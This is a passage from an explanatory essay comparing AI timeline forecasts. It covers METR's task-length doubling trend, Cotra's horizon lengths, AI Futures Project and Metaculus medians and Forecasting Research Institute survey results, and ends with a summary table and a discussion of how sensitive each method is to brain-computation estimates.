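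From 2019 to 2025, this length doubled about every seven months. More recent estimates, including one in the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), put the doubling time at about four months. If Mythos Preview could do 16-hour tasks when METR tested it in March 2026, reaching tasks that take a working year (about 2,000 hours) would require about seven more doublings. That would happen in mid-2028 on the four-month trend and in spring 2030 on the seven-month trend.

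Such a model would still fail half the time. METR's tasks also have clear measures of success, which much real work lacks. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) required 80% reliability and assumed task length doubles every 170 days. It projected that models would handle month-long tasks in about four years, though the author was not very confident in extending the trend that far.

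Cotra's horizon lengths and METR's results measure different things, though the 2026 retrospective uses METR's results to test Cotra's figures. Cotra's horizon length is how much experience a model needs in training before developers can tell whether a change helped, while METR measures how long a task the finished model can do. A model might learn from short examples and still manage long tasks.

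The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, pays close attention to METR's trend. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which reviews the group's scenario of rapid AI progress, gives Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of coding as 2029 and his colleague Eli Lifland's as the early 2030s. They expect AI far beyond human ability to follow one to two years later, because by then AI would be doing AI research.

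On Metaculus, a website where anyone can post predictions, the median forecast in July 2026 for the "first general AI system" was October 2032, with about 1,900 people taking part. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median forecast for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

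Part of the difference comes from definitions. The institute's AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is a much higher standard than automating coding. Its dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert gave that only an 80% chance, so the date by which such an expert would consider AGI more likely than not is later than 2050. But the institute says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

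| Forecast | Milestone | Median | Role of facts about the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | human-level AI | about 2010 | determine the date, together with the growth of computing |
| Cotra, 2020 | transformative AI | 2052 | set the target, but growth rates matter more |
| Davidson's model with newer data | AGI | 2030 | same as Cotra |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures | full automation of coding | 2029 | very little |
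| Metaculus, July 2026 | first general AI system | October 2032 | up to each forecaster |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AGI by a strict definition | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | up to each forecaster |

If neuroscientists found that the brain does a thousand times more computation than Carlsmith thinks, Moravec's method would give a later date and Cotra's would shift by a few years. METR's measurements would stay the same, because they come from watching machines do tasks. Forecasts that extend METR's trend are much more vulnerable to a slowdown in computing, or to evidence that AI agents can't do long jobs when nobody has defined success.
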